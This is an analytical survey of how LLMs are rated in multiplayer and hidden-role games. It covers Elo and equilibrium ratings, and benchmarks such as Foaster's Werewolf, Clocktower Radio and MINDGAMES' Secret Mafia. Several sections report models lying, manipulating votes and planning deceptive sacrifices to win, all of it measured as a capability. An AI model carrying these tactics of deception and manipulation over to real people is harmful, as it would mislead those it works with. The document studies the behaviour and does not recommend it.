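P(order 1, 2, …, *n*) = π₁/(π₁ + … + πₙ) × π₂/(π₂ + … + πₙ) × … × πₙ₋₁/(πₙ₋₁ + πₙ)

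If three players have strengths 4, 2 and 1, the chance that they finish in that order is 4/7 × 2/3, or 38 percent.

This way of rating players by finishing order assumes that the odds of A finishing ahead of B don't depend on who else is playing. Diplomacy is almost a counterexample by design. If A plays France and B plays Germany, replacing England's player with one that reliably allies with Germany will change those odds, even though A and B haven't changed. The organiser also has to decide what counts as second place, and models may rank differently by supply centers than by how long they survived. Hidden-role games have no finishing order, since a whole side wins together, and ranking Werewolf players by survival would reward villagers for staying unnoticed.

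### Cycles and copies

Suppose model A beats model B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 70 percent of their games. This could happen if each model's lies deceive only the model it usually beats. A single rating per model cannot represent this cycle, because A's rating would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Bradley–Terry gives all three the same rating and so predicts 50 percent for every pairing, which is off by 20 percentage points.

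If an exact copy of C joins the pool and every pair plays equally often, B averages 56.7 percent because it beats both copies, while C and its copy each average 50 percent and A averages 43.3 percent. Bradley–Terry also now ranks B above A, by 70 points, and predicts that B will win 60 percent of their games, although A wins 70 percent.

Some cycles in published tables will be due to chance. If three models are equally good, the winners of their pairwise series will form a cycle one time in four. An evaluator can't distinguish such a cycle from a real one with only ten games per pair. If each pair plays a few hundred games, the full table of pairwise results is more informative than any rating calculated from it.

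Duplicate games can affect ratings, as duplicate models can. *SocialGym* (2026) rated ten models on 18 competitive games, six of them hidden-role games, and those six alone reproduce the overall ranking. The order is different on matrix games, where players choose from a table of payoffs. Gemma3-4B comes second on these, and the larger Gemma3-12B comes last, 166 points behind. Doubling the number of matrix games could therefore shift the overall ranking without testing anything new.

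In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated how such repetition affects developers who try to maximise a rating. Each round of the simulation added the new model with the highest Elo rating. Over 32 trials, the models increasingly specialised in whichever skill the questions tested most often, at the expense of the others.

### Equilibrium ratings

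Liu and colleagues' alternative uses game theory to decide how much each opponent and each question should count. The idea is easiest to see in its older two-player form, Nash averaging. Imagine two people who each secretly pick a model from the pool and win if their model beats the other's. In the cycle above, a person who always picks A can be beaten by one who picks C. The best plan is to pick A, B and C with equal probability. If both people do this, neither can gain by changing plan alone, so the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium. Each model's rating is its average win rate against this mixture, which is 50 percent for all three.

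If a copy of C joins the pool, the two Cs split the third of the picks that C had, and all the ratings stay the same. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) calls this property clone invariance. A very weak newcomer doesn't affect the other ratings either, because nobody would pick it. A strong newcomer can change them a lot. Suppose it beats A 90 percent of the time and B and C 60 percent of the time. Both people now always pick the newcomer, so only results against it count. A, B and C were level before, but now B and C are 10 percentage points short of an even score and A is 40 short.

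Liu and colleagues extend this to three players, in an application to chatbots rather than games. One player picks a question, a second (the "king") picks a model to answer it, and a third (the "rebel") picks a model to challenge the king's. The king wants its model's answer to be the better one, the rebel wants the opposite, and the first player wants a question that separates the two models. To stop the rebel from simply copying the king, the rebel gets the worst possible payoff if both pick the same model. The rating of a model is then

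rating(*a*) = payoff from always picking *a* − payoff at the equilibrium

with the other two players' choices held fixed. Because nobody can gain by switching away from an equilibrium, no rating is above zero.

The researchers tested the method on 17 models' answers to 500 questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They then added copies of questions on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo rank had fallen a long way after 250 copies, but its equilibrium rank was still first after 500. The paper acknowledges that judges may favor their own answers, so the first place is weak evidence that Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best model. The stability of the equilibrium ranking when questions are duplicated is the more useful finding.

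A game with three or more players can have many equilibria, which may give different ratings. A common way to choose among them is to take the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the choices most evenly. But ordinary entropy counts a copy as a separate option, and Liu and colleagues found that copies could then change the ratings. They replaced it with an "affinity entropy" that treats similar options as one. The ratings also depend on the kind of equilibrium. Three models tied for first place when the players could coordinate their choices, but not when each player chose independently.

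Google DeepMind's *polarix*, an open-source library for these ratings, includes an example with five invented models and three tasks. The strong generalist, which scores 5, 4 and 5, gets the top rating of zero although it is not the best at any task. One specialist has a substantial share of the equilibrium because it is the best at the second task, even though its scores of 3, 5 and 2 are no better on average than those of a model labelled "weak". The example uses the maximum-entropy equilibrium, so a user who needs protection against copies should check which entropy the calculation uses.

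Game Arena applies this approach to Werewolf. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) introduces Werewolf as the platform's first team game. Kelly's announcement shows an "Equilibrium Rating" for Werewolf next to ordinary Elo for chess. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues call the method Game Theoretic Evaluation and say the published figure is a mean Net Rating. This is the sum of a model's contributions from each role, and zero is the break-even point. The roles presumably replace the tasks in the *polarix* example. The breakdown by role can show where a model is weak. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, both from 2025, had negative contributions as the Seer, perhaps because they struggled to share what they knew without drawing suspicion.

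The rating is not a win rate, and the Elo formula cannot convert it into one. The equilibrium also does not necessarily remove the influence of the opponent pool. If the calculation starts from each model's average win rate in each role, those averages depend on which other models played, so adding many weak models would change them before the equilibrium is calculated.

The methods differ most clearly when the pool contains a cycle, a copy or a new entrant:

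| Method | Cycle | Exact copy of a model | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | Hidden in the average | Can change the order | Changes every average |
| Elo | Ratings depend on who played whom last | Can change the order | Starts at a default rating and moves by at most *K* points a game |
| Bradley–Terry | Equal ratings if the cycle is symmetric | Can change the order | Needs a new fit, and both wins and losses unless the fit has a penalty |
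| TrueSkill | Same weakness as Elo | Can change the order | Starts with a large uncertainty and moves quickly |
| Plackett–Luce | Same weakness as Bradley–Terry | Can change the order | Should leave the odds between the others unchanged, but may not |
| Equilibrium rating | Keeps the whole cycle in the mixture | No effect if the tie-break ignores copies | No effect if weak, possibly a new order if strong |

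### What a published rating should state

A rating should be published with the date of the games and a list of the models in the pool, including their exact versions and settings. Game Arena's first Werewolf leaderboard, for example, gave its evaluation date as January 22, 2026. A model that plays no worse after that date can still fall in rank because better models have joined the pool.

The organiser should also publish the schedule, including how many games each pair played and how models were assigned to tables. For chess, Google announced an all-play-all schedule with more than a hundred matches per pair. *MINDGAMES* froze all entries before its final stage, reset the ratings and required each agent to play at least 50 games of Secret Mafia. It also reports total reward alongside TrueSkill, because any rating is sensitive to the schedule and to how the organiser defines a result. For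 hidden-role games, readers need the share of games each model played in each role and its results in that role, so that those who care more about deception than detection can weight the roles differently.

The last item is a margin of error, which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculated by bootstrapping. They drew games at random from their record of 31,472, with repeats allowed, and recalculated all the ratings. They did this 1,000 times to see how much the ratings varied. The draw has to take whole games, because teammates share one result. *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, for example, counts each episode of a team game as four records, which should stay together in the draw. Bootstrapping accounts only for luck in the games played, not for the choice of opponents.

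If two models split 100 games evenly, the margin of error on their Elo gap is about ±68 points. In *SocialGym*'s negotiation games, nine of the ten models were within 27 points of each other, which gives the higher-rated model in any pair an expected win rate of at most 54 percent. The data could not separate any two of the nine, so the results do not support ranking them from second to tenth.

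## Matches in which one model fills a whole side

In team matches, copies of one model play a whole side, which makes it easy to credit a win to a model and keeps the number of games needed relatively low. Two Werewolf benchmarks and two Blood on the Clocktower benchmarks use this format, and together they cover models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6 Astra.

### Bidding for the right to speak

The ranking from the 2024 tournament that Bailis and colleagues held is out of date, but the tournament exposed a weakness in team matches that still matters. Three Gemini models and three GPT models first played within their own families, and the best of each, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4, then played ten final games against each other. Gemini 1.5 Pro came out ahead, mainly because of its play on the village side.

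Players bid for the right to speak, so they chose how much to talk. GPT-4's two wolves averaged 3.13 of the eight speeches per round, and Gemini's two wolves averaged 1.75. GPT-4 gave long, formal speeches about working together, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was brief, sarcastic and sometimes irritable. Bailis and colleagues report that both models seemed to notice the difference and use it to identify the other team. Because GPT-4's wolves spoke more, they gave the Gemini villagers more evidence to judge them by.

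When one model plays all the villagers and another plays all the wolves, anyone who writes in a different style is on the other side. A villager that recognises its own style can therefore find the wolves without following the argument, and so without the kind of deduction that Werewolf is supposed to test.

In the first phase of the tournament, each model also played five games against itself. Every model except GPT-3.5 won 40 to 60 percent of these games as the village, or two or three out of five, and Bailis and colleagues took the results as a sign that the rules favored neither side. For any one model, though, five games are too few to rule out a large advantage for one side, since a village with a true win rate of 70 percent would also win two or three games out of five 44 percent of the time.

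Bailis and colleagues also measured how often a village exiled a wolf that its Seer had correctly named. GPT-4o's villages did so 91 percent of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 55 percent. These figures are probably 10 out of 11 and 6 out of 11, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Even with more games, a high rate would be hard to interpret because the same model played both the Seer and the villagers. It may mean that the model argues well as the Seer or that it is too easily persuaded as a villager.

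### GPT-5's 58 wins in 60 games

Foaster's 2025 Werewolf benchmark has six players, two of them wolves, with a Seer and a Witch on the village side. Before the first night, the players elect a mayor, who breaks ties in the daytime votes. Foaster added the election because players usually have little to discuss on the first day, and the election gives them candidacies and votes to argue about. Each of the seven models played ten games against each of the others, for a total of 210 games and 60 per model. The news site The Decoder gives the same total but reports ten games per role, which would make 420.

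GPT-5 won 96.7 percent of its games, or 58 out of 60. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 63.3 percent, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, came last with 15 percent. The overall Elo ratings are the averages of each model's two role ratings:

| Model | As wolves | As villagers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,508 | 1,476 | 1,492 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,163 | 1,360 | 1,261 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,103 | 1,273 | 1,188 |
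| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 1,077 | 1,274 | 1,176 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1,107 | 1,239 | 1,173 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 1,168 | 1,091 | 1,130 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 931 | 1,030 | 980 |

The first and last places are reliable despite the small sample. A model that wins 58 of 60 games probably has a true win rate between 89 and 99 percent against the same opponents. The middle of the table is much less certain. Only 15 points separate third place from fifth, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro's 73-point lead over third place is within the margin of error for 60 games.

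The ratings probably understate GPT-5's lead. Under the Elo formula, they correspond to a win rate of about 87 percent against these six opponents, ten percentage points below GPT-5's actual win rate. The seven ratings average 1,200, presumably the starting value, so GPT-5's rating was probably still rising when the games ended.

Kimi-K2 is an average wolf compared with the other models (17 points above the mean) and a poor villager (158 below). Its wolf rating is 77 points above its villager rating, but this gap reflects its weakness as a villager, not a special skill at deception. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also close to average as a wolf, but 111 points above the mean as a villager.

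Foaster later added Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and a newer version of Kimi-K2, all from 2025. The best of them was 266 points behind GPT-5 as wolves and 164 behind as villagers. The new Kimi-K2 eliminated a wolf on the first day in 45 percent of its games as the village, up from 27.5 percent for the old version. Voting out a random player on the first day would eliminate a wolf 40 percent of the time if the first night's victim died, and 33 percent if the Witch saved that player. The new version therefore did about as well as chance and the old one did worse, though Foaster presents the change as a significant improvement.

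### Manipulation and the mayor's vote

Foaster's "manipulation success", the share of days on which the village eliminates a villager while the model plays the wolves, needs the same comparison with chance. On the first day GPT-5 scored about 93 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60, Kimi-K2 53, Gemini 2.5 Flash 50, GPT-5-mini 41, Qwen3 40 and GPT-OSS 14. A random elimination would remove a villager 60 percent of the time, or 67 percent after a save by the Witch. Only GPT-5's wolves clearly beat that. GPT-OSS's wolves were so easy to spot that the opposing villagers did far better than they would have by eliminating players at random.

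On the second day GPT-5 again scored 93 percent, while every other model's figure fell. Foaster takes this as evidence that GPT-5 can keep up a deception as the village learns more, but the mayor's casting vote complicates the comparison. If two wolves and two villagers are left and one of the wolves is mayor, the wolves can vote together and the mayor can break a 2–2 tie in their favor. The village then loses whatever anyone says that day. As a wolf, GPT-5 always ran for mayor and almost always won, so some of its success on the second day may come from winning that election before the first night.

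In one game against a village of GPT-OSS players, the GPT-5 wolf Diana won the election for mayor by five votes to one after promising structure and accountability. The next day, a villager called Frank nearly claimed to be the Seer. As mayor, Diana banned further claims, limited the vote to two players, both innocent, and announced that a tie would eliminate one of them, Charlie. Diana's private reasoning shows a plan to get rid of Charlie by day and kill Frank the following night. The village eliminated Charlie. Diana told few outright lies and gained most from controlling what the village could discuss and vote on.

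Most of the other models' wolves were less careful. When nobody dies in the night, only the wolves and the Witch know whom the wolves attacked. A Gemini 2.5 Pro wolf named the victim in public as though everyone knew, and a village of GPT-5 players voted it out. A Kimi-K2 wolf made the same slip, then explained its knowledge by claiming to be the Witch. The claim kept it in the game until the real Witch poisoned it.

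To see which speeches change minds, Foaster studied one game in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played the villagers and Gemini 2.5 Flash played the wolves. After every message, it recorded how willing each villager was, on a scale from 0 to 100, to eliminate a wolf named Nina. The Seer, Eve, knew that Nina was a wolf but did not say so, and instead pointed to Nina's bid for mayor, which only one other player had supported. Three villagers' scores rose from between 45 and 60 to between 65 and 75. Then Nina and her partner gave almost the same excuse, and Bob, one of the three villagers, declared that he would vote for Nina. Bob's score rose from 65 to 85, and the other two rose by 10 and 12 points.

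Bailis and colleagues had tried a simpler version in 2024, asking players for a trial vote after each speech. In the debate they describe, the Doctor distrusted the real Seer until another player backed her. In both games, the deciding speech came from a supporter rather than the Seer, who had the information. Two games are too few to establish a general rule, and the scores are only the models' own reports of their intentions, but the method comes closer to measuring persuasion than counting wins does.

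### A league with margins of a hundred points

Clocktower Radio's league covers far more models. By May 13, 2026, it had 27 entries and 1,560 games of Blood on the Clocktower, all with eight players and in mirrored pairs. Those games make 780 matches, or about two for each of the 351 possible pairings, so two models' relative ratings depend largely on how each did against other models.

On May 1, Clocktower Radio ranked Kimi K2.6 first, with a Bradley–Terry rating of 1,747 ± 105 after 34 matches. MiMo-V2.5-Pro was four points behind after 26 matches. By May 13 the two had swapped places, Kimi's rating had dropped to 1,712, and its win rate on the evil side had fallen from 74 percent to 62 percent. New models in a league like this often have a lucky or unlucky start, which more games correct.

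Even on May 13, the top eight models' ratings were too close to show which was best. They ranged from 1,666 to 1,737, and the margin of error on the gap between two of these models is about 100 points. Differences between the top and the middle of the table are more reliable. For example, MiMo-V2.5-Pro was 176 points ahead of Grok 4.1 Fast, well outside that margin.

The good side won 60 percent of all games, so an average model wins 60 percent of its games as good and 40 percent as evil. DeepSeek V3.2, a model from 2025, won 13 percent as good and 37 percent as evil. Its win rate as evil was nearly average and matched that of Grok 4.1 Fast, whose overall rating was 343 points higher. DeepSeek's low place in the table comes almost entirely from its play as good. It played only about 30 games on each side, but the gap between its results in the two roles is too large for chance to explain.

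The league also lists several models at more than one reasoning setting. Grok 4.1 Fast gained 139 points when it reasoned before answering, and GPT-5 mini gained 173 between low and medium effort. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was 93 points worse at medium effort than at low, a difference only just outside the margin of error. Each rating therefore applies to a model at a particular setting, and comparing two leagues requires knowing the settings used in both.

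Some of the evil team's wins depended little on clever lying. Evil wins immediately if the players execute the Saint, a good character. Players did this 71 times, which may account for about one in nine of evil's wins.

### The Demon who accused a minion

In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Patel (2026) tested newer models at the same game. He published his results on November 5, 2026, after 386 team matches. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the strongest player, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Patel concludes that GPT-6 Astra wins about 92 percent of games between the two.

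The 92 percent is calculated from the 430-point gap using the Elo formula, and the two models' actual record against each other may differ. If each rating had a margin of 100 points, as many of Clocktower Radio's do, the gap could be roughly 290 to 570 points and the win rate 84 to 96 percent, so Astra would still clearly be the better player. Patel spent about $20,000 on the benchmark, or about $50 for each rated game. Halving the margins of error would require four times as many games and cost him about $60,000 more.

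*El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), an article on a web-hosting company's blog, reports that GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 580 points below Astra on the benchmark, which puts it about 150 points below Claude Opus 4.6. In Clocktower Radio's league, however, GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort is 64 points above Claude Opus 4.6. The margin of error on that gap is about 88 points, so the league's games don't settle which model is better, but they are hard to reconcile with a 150-point deficit. Different reasoning settings, prompts or opponents could each explain the disagreement. Such differences are unlikely to reverse a lead as large as Astra's, but smaller gaps may not carry over from one benchmark to the other.

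In one game Patel describes, GPT-6 Astra played the evil side and Claude Opus 5.5 played the good side. The Demon, named Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who gets a clue about who is evil. Alex, one of the minions, was the Baron, whose power works even if he is dead. Alex whispered that he was expendable and that Harper should accuse him. He added that if the good side had an Undertaker, who learns the character of an executed player, the Undertaker would back up Harper's story.

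Harper accused Alex, and the players executed him. The good side's Undertaker then announced that Alex had been the Baron and that Harper's information was therefore real. From then on, the other players trusted Harper more than anyone else. Harper killed them night after night, and evil won.

The Undertaker was right about Alex but drew the wrong conclusion about Harper. An Investigator might know that Alex was evil, but the Demon would too, because the Demon knows the minions from the start. Harper's accusation was good evidence that Harper was not an ordinary player guessing, but much weaker evidence that Harper was not the Demon, because that inference assumed the evil team would not give up one of its own. The assumption is reasonable when losing a minion hurts the team, but Alex had chosen himself as the sacrifice because losing him would hurt it very little.

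According to Blanco, this is where OpenAI's and Anthropic's models differ most. OpenAI's models are more sceptical of a single piece of evidence and do better on the good side. The two companies' models perform almost equally well on the evil side, so OpenAI's advantage in this benchmark comes more from detecting lies than from telling them.

In another of Patel's games, Claude Opus 5.5 played evil against Claude Opus 4.6. The good players had correctly identified the Demon, Jules, and were about to execute him. One of the minions could become the new Demon if Jules died, so she joined the attack on him and proposed a test. She argued that if the game continued after Jules's execution, he could not have been the Demon, and the players should execute Harper next. Harper, who had been urging the others to execute Jules and had truthfully claimed to be the Saint, agreed to the test. Jules used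 his last words to urge the others to follow through on it.

The test was misleading because Jules was the Demon, and the game would continue because the minion had taken his place. The good players could have anticipated this from the rules. In Clocktower Radio's league, a minion with this power replaced a dead Demon 137 times in 1,560 games. Patel reports that current models are still limited in their reasoning and long-game planning, and both of these villages made mistakes of that kind when they accepted a neat argument without asking what else could explain the same facts.

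### When evil players did not cooperate

Claude agents showed much less teamwork in an earlier experiment. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, models from 2024 and 2025, played a few dozen games of Blood on the Clocktower. Each player had a private notes file and wrote itself five pieces of strategic advice after every night. The evil players knew one another and could send private messages, but their plans rarely went beyond asking others to support a vote.

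The evil players missed some obvious opportunities. The Demon learns three good characters that are not in the game, which minions can safely pretend to be, but no Demon passed them on to its minions. The Spy, a minion who knows every player's character, never told the Demon which good players were the most dangerous. When the experimenter added instructions to share such information, the evil players used the tactics in the instructions but invented no others. Haiku, the weakest of the three models at the game, was the only one whose evil players messaged each other without prompting, and those messages contained little of use.

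Alex's offer to die for the Demon is a big step forward from this. He came up with the plan himself and worked out how a good player's power would make it more convincing. The most likely reason for the improvement is that GPT-6 Astra, the model that played Alex, is more than a year newer than the Claude 4 models. But Patel's harness is different too, and the experiment with hints showed how much a few lines of instructions can change how evil players behave. Patel also picked the games he describes because they impressed him. They show that current models are capable of such a scheme, but not how often they try one or how often it fails.

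### What copies have in common

Copies of a model share its habits, which can help or hurt them as a team. Foaster found that wolves of the same model often gave themselves away by sounding alike. Two GPT-OSS wolves defended themselves with almost the same speech about the Witch's timing. A villager remarked, "They just read the same script, word for word," and the village eliminated both. Grok 4's wolves backed each other so promptly that a village of Qwen3 players identified them as a pair on the first day. Either model might have been harder to catch with a different model as its partner. Their wolf ratings therefore depend on how much two copies resemble each other as well as on how well they lie.

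On the majority side, similar players tend to make the same mistakes. In one game of the Claude experiment, a player invented a rule about which characters always receive true information. Three teammates repeated it as fact when explaining their votes. None of them questioned it, even in private reasoning, although they happened to be right about the Demon.

A side's majority vote can be less accurate when its members think alike. If five villagers each pick the right one of two suspects 60 percent of the time, and they judge independently, the majority is right 68 percent of the time. If all five always reach the same judgment, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time. Copies of one model fall somewhere in between, because they have different information and their answers are partly random.

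Similarity may also affect whom a model trusts. *Agent Island*, a study of 999 games in which 49 models competed individually, found that players were more likely to support a finalist from their own provider than one from another. The preference was strongest among OpenAI's models and weakest among Anthropic's. If villagers in a team match trust players who resemble them, they will usually be right, because most of those players are on their side. The same habit would be risky in a game where a wolf might be a copy of the villager's own model.

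An evaluator could remove stylistic clues by having a separate model rewrite every speech in the same neutral voice, though this would also remove some of what makes a speech persuasive. An evaluator could also change one player and keep the others fixed. *hidden role games as a trusted model eval* does this with a short version of Werewolf, giving the models pseudonyms and swapping them in one at a time, with GPT-5-mini as the baseline. Each new model then has to work with players whose habits it may not share, as an AI agent would when dealing with other companies' agents. This method requires many more games than team matches do.

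## Hidden-role games with different models at one table

At a mixed table, a model's results depend on its teammates as well as its opponents. Suppose a pair of wolves wins only if neither gives itself away. A careful model avoids this in 80 percent of its games and a careless one in 40 percent. Two careful wolves then win 64 percent of the time, a careful one with a careless partner 32 percent, and two careless ones 16 percent, so changing the partner changes either model's win rate by a factor of two. Opponents matter too, since even a careless wolf will look skilful against villagers who believe everything they hear.

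If the organiser assigns partners at random, this luck evens out over many games. With an equal mix of partners, the careful model wins 48 percent and the careless one 24 percent, so the ranking is still right. But the gap is only 24 points, compared with 48 in a team match, so measuring it takes about four times as many games. The organiser also learns how a model plays with partners unlike itself.

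Even an accurate win rate may not show which skill produced it. In a Carnegie Mellon thesis, Mirakhor (2026) describes a benchmark based on Among Us in which players state, at fixed points in each meeting, what they believe about the others. It covers 21 model families and more than 8,700 games. Ratings based on wins tracked how well models playing as crewmates detected impostors, but not how well models playing as impostors deceived others. The players' stated beliefs were well calibrated, so an evaluator could use them to measure detection and deception directly.

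### Invalid moves in Secret Mafia

*MINDGAMES* describes a NeurIPS 2025 competition that drew 944 agents from 76 teams across four games. Each agent was a model plus any prompts, code or extra training its team gave it. One game was Secret Mafia, a six-player version of Werewolf with two Mafia, a Detective, a Doctor and two Villagers. The agents played 6,214 games of it. The Efficient division admitted only open models with fewer than nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards, while the Unlimited division had no such limit.

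The harness accepts a vote only if it names a living player in the required format. It prompts an agent again after an invalid vote and removes the agent from the game after a second in a row. The rules for special powers are more lenient. If a Doctor tries to protect a dead player, for example, the harness corrects the move and the game continues.

Removing one player can decide a game this small. If the Mafia kill someone on the first night, five players are left, two of them Mafia. If one of the other three is then removed for casting two invalid votes, the Mafia win, two against two, before the group has voted anyone out. If a Mafia member is removed for the same error, one Mafia is left against three opponents. Games that ended through errors lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual 8 to 12.

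An agent that always casts valid votes will therefore win some games without deducing anything or persuading anyone. Other agents' errors also tend to favor it. An error-free Mafia member starts with one teammate and four opponents, so if those five are equally error-prone, the first to drop out is more likely to be an opponent. *MINDGAMES* calls this the "error-survival confound", because a high rank may reflect surviving other agents' errors rather than skill at the game.

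In the final stage, 444 of the 882 Secret Mafia games (50.3 percent) contained at least one invalid move, down from 77.9 percent in the first stage. For the leading agents in the Efficient division, nearly every game did:

| Team | Games | Win rate | Games with an error of its own | Games with an error by another agent | Games in which another agent forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming | 130 | 73% | 4 | 129 | 61 |
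| Tungsten | 132 | 64% | 10 | 131 | 63 |
| Odyssean | 106 | 46% | 0 | 105 | 46 |
| Phoebus | 122 | 48% | 11 | 121 | 58 |
| Order of the Phoenix | 132 | 14% | 111 | 92 | 53 |

Much of this comes from one agent in a very small pool. The division had seven ranked agents, and their game counts add up to 133 six-player games. The agent from Order of the Phoenix therefore played in all but one game, and it made errors in 111. In the rest of the final stage, about 42 percent of games contained an error, which is still above 30 percent. *MINDGAMES* advises reading a leaderboard as a test of robustness above that rate if the failed games also end before half their usual length.

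Errors do not explain the whole ranking, however. The top four agents all made few errors and met nearly the same opponents, yet their win rates ranged from 46 to 73 percent. Odyssean's agent made no errors and lost more than half its games. RLGaming's agent, the leader, finished 27 percentage points ahead of it, more than twice the margin of error, so the leader probably also played better.

The ratings are harder to interpret than the win rates. In the Unlimited division, one agent won 77 percent of its 53 games but finished with a TrueSkill rating of −0.1, far below the starting value of 25. The ten highest-rated agents all won more than half their games, yet none was rated above 14. Ratings probably drifted downward because TrueSkill adds up the strengths of the players on each side, and one side had four players while the other had two.

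Some agents also revealed their roles by accident because their private reasoning leaked into their public messages. Several teams fixed this by having their software pass on only the part of each reply meant for the other players. Such a leak makes a model look bad at lying, although the fault lies in the software around it.

### A frozen pool of opponents

The organisers responded by releasing MG-Ref, a frozen reference pool of saved copies of agents that ranked highly and rarely forfeited. For Secret Mafia, the pool contains the first four agents in the table, which forfeited between 0 and 9 percent of their games, compared with 33 percent for the agent from Order of the Phoenix.

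A new agent plays 96 games against the pool of four reference agents, and only the new agent's rating changes. Each game has six seats, so one reference agent fills two of them. Each reference agent takes the extra seat in 24 games, four for each of the six seats the new agent can occupy.

Opponents in the pool rarely forfeit, so a newcomer has to win most of its games by playing. The pool also prevents what the organisers call rating farming. In the first stage, entrants could raise their ratings by repeatedly beating weak baseline agents that were always online. Two agents tested a year apart can also face the same opponents with the same deals, so their results are directly comparable.

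The resulting test is narrow. After 96 games, the margin of error on a win rate is about ±10 points, and for the 32 or so games that the newcomer plays as Mafia it is ±17 points. The organisers suggest that stable ratings need more than 15 active agents, and they warn that the pool will drift away from any live leaderboard. The reference agents also run on small models. If frontier agents beat them almost every time, the benchmark will have saturated, as a fixed set of questions can, and its results will no longer show which frontier agent is best.

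### Role gaps and the random-play edge

*SocialGym* measured the role gaps of ten models in six hidden-role games. It used team matches, so mismatched partners did not affect the gaps. The models date from 2025 or earlier and most are small, so the size of the gaps is now more interesting than the ranking.

The gap between a model's minority-side and majority-side ratings exceeded 100 Elo points in 37 of the 60 combinations of model and game, and the median gap was 190 points.

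Part of each gap comes from the rules. To estimate that part, *SocialGym* also calculated the gap for games in which every player moves at random, and subtracted it:

adjusted gap = (minority rating − majority rating) − (the same difference under random play)

In Chameleon, four players know a secret word and the fifth, the Chameleon, has to pretend to know it. All ten models rated higher as the Chameleon than as players who knew the word, by 338 points on average. Random play already gives the Chameleon a 200-point lead, so the remaining 138 points come from how the models play.

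The adjustment can reverse the conclusion. In Spyfall, the spy is the only player who doesn't know the location and tries to hide that. All ten models rated lower as the spy, but random players did even worse in that role. After subtracting the random players' gap, all ten models come out stronger as the spy, by 169 points on average. In Werewolf, eight of the ten models rated higher as wolves, but the average adjusted gap is −23 points. The rules give wolves an advantage, and most of the models reduced it slightly.

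Within a game, the subtraction shifts every model's gap by the same amount, so it cannot change which model leans most toward deception. It also does not remove the influence of the opponent pool, which *SocialGym* checked with self-play. GPT-5-mini's wolves won 89 percent of games against the other models but only 37 percent against GPT-5-mini villagers. Those villagers cast 77 percent of their votes for a wolf, while the four smallest models' villagers did no better than chance, so much of the wolves' high rating comes from playing weak opponents.

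Self-play cannot separate skill as a wolf from skill as a villager either, because a low win rate for the wolves could mean poor wolves or good villagers. In self-play, wolves won 37 percent of games with GPT-5-mini and 40 percent with GPT-4o, compared with 50 to 90 percent with every other model. Good villagers are the likelier explanation for the two low rates, because GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o were also the strongest models overall.

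In another experiment, *SocialGym* replayed 270 deals of Werewolf without the discussion to test whether these results depend on conversation. The wolves' win rate rose from 56 to 73 percent, and the win rate of GPT-5-mini's villagers fell from 96 to 30 percent. Removing the discussion also removes a chance to reason before voting, so a third version gave each player a private reasoning turn instead. GPT-5-mini's villagers then won 22 percent of their games. They had needed information from the other players, especially the Seer's findings, which nobody could share without the discussion.

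### Resistance and Avalon

Avalon derives from The Resistance, which has the same quests and team votes but no Merlin or Assassin. The minority players in The Resistance are called spies. The two sides win almost equally often when everyone plays at random, so differences in win rate between roles come from how the models play.

GPT-5-mini had the highest rating on the Resistance side (1,296), which tries to prevent sabotage, but a middling rating as the spies (1,076), who try to carry it out. Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, was rated only 26 points lower as the spies (1,050) but nearly 700 points lower on the Resistance side (603).

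The team proposals and votes show why. A team chosen at random includes a spy 79 percent of the time. When GPT-5-mini led on the Resistance side, 43 percent of the teams it proposed included a spy, while most of the open models stayed close to 79 percent. Qwen2.5-3B was near chance as a leader and did worse than chance as a voter, approving 22 percent of teams with a spy and only 7 percent of teams without one. When it played against itself, the spies won all 60 games.

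Recent Avalon research has focused more on single models and new methods than on tournaments among frontier models. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) comes closest to comparing current models, with GPT-5.4 as the opponent. Its own agent, which turns the game history into structured notes, came within about one percentage point of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* reports that the largest reasoning models play Avalon well but need a lot of computation for each move, and that smaller versions trained to imitate them play much worse. It instead uses a separate probability model to infer who is likely to be evil, while the language model handles the conversation.

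The most detailed study of how a current model plays is *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), a self-play experiment in which GPT-5.1 filled every seat in 188 games. In one series, five players kept their names for 50 games and wrote notes on one another after each game, when the roles were revealed. By game 20, Alice and Diana had received the most compliments in these notes, such as "trustworthy", and Bob and Eve the fewest. Over the remaining 30 games, Alice and Diana served on approved teams 150 times, 46 percent more than Bob and Eve, who served 103 times.

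All five players were the same model, so their reputations could not reflect differences in skill and may have come from luck in the early deals. Bob's fellow players called him "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he had a good role, and never after games in which he had an evil one. Players dealt good roles more often early on would therefore receive more praise. If a tournament lets models remember each other, this luck could carry over into later games, which is a reason to clear their memories between rated games.

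Ellawela also varied how long the model reasoned before acting. At medium or high reasoning effort, evil players let an early quest succeed in 9 of 12 games, apparently to gain trust. At low effort, they did so in none of the six games in this series and in 27 of 76 in the other. Longer reasoning probably encourages this tactic, but 12 games are too few to show by how much, or whether it leads to more wins.

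### Speaking order and votes in the Impostor Game

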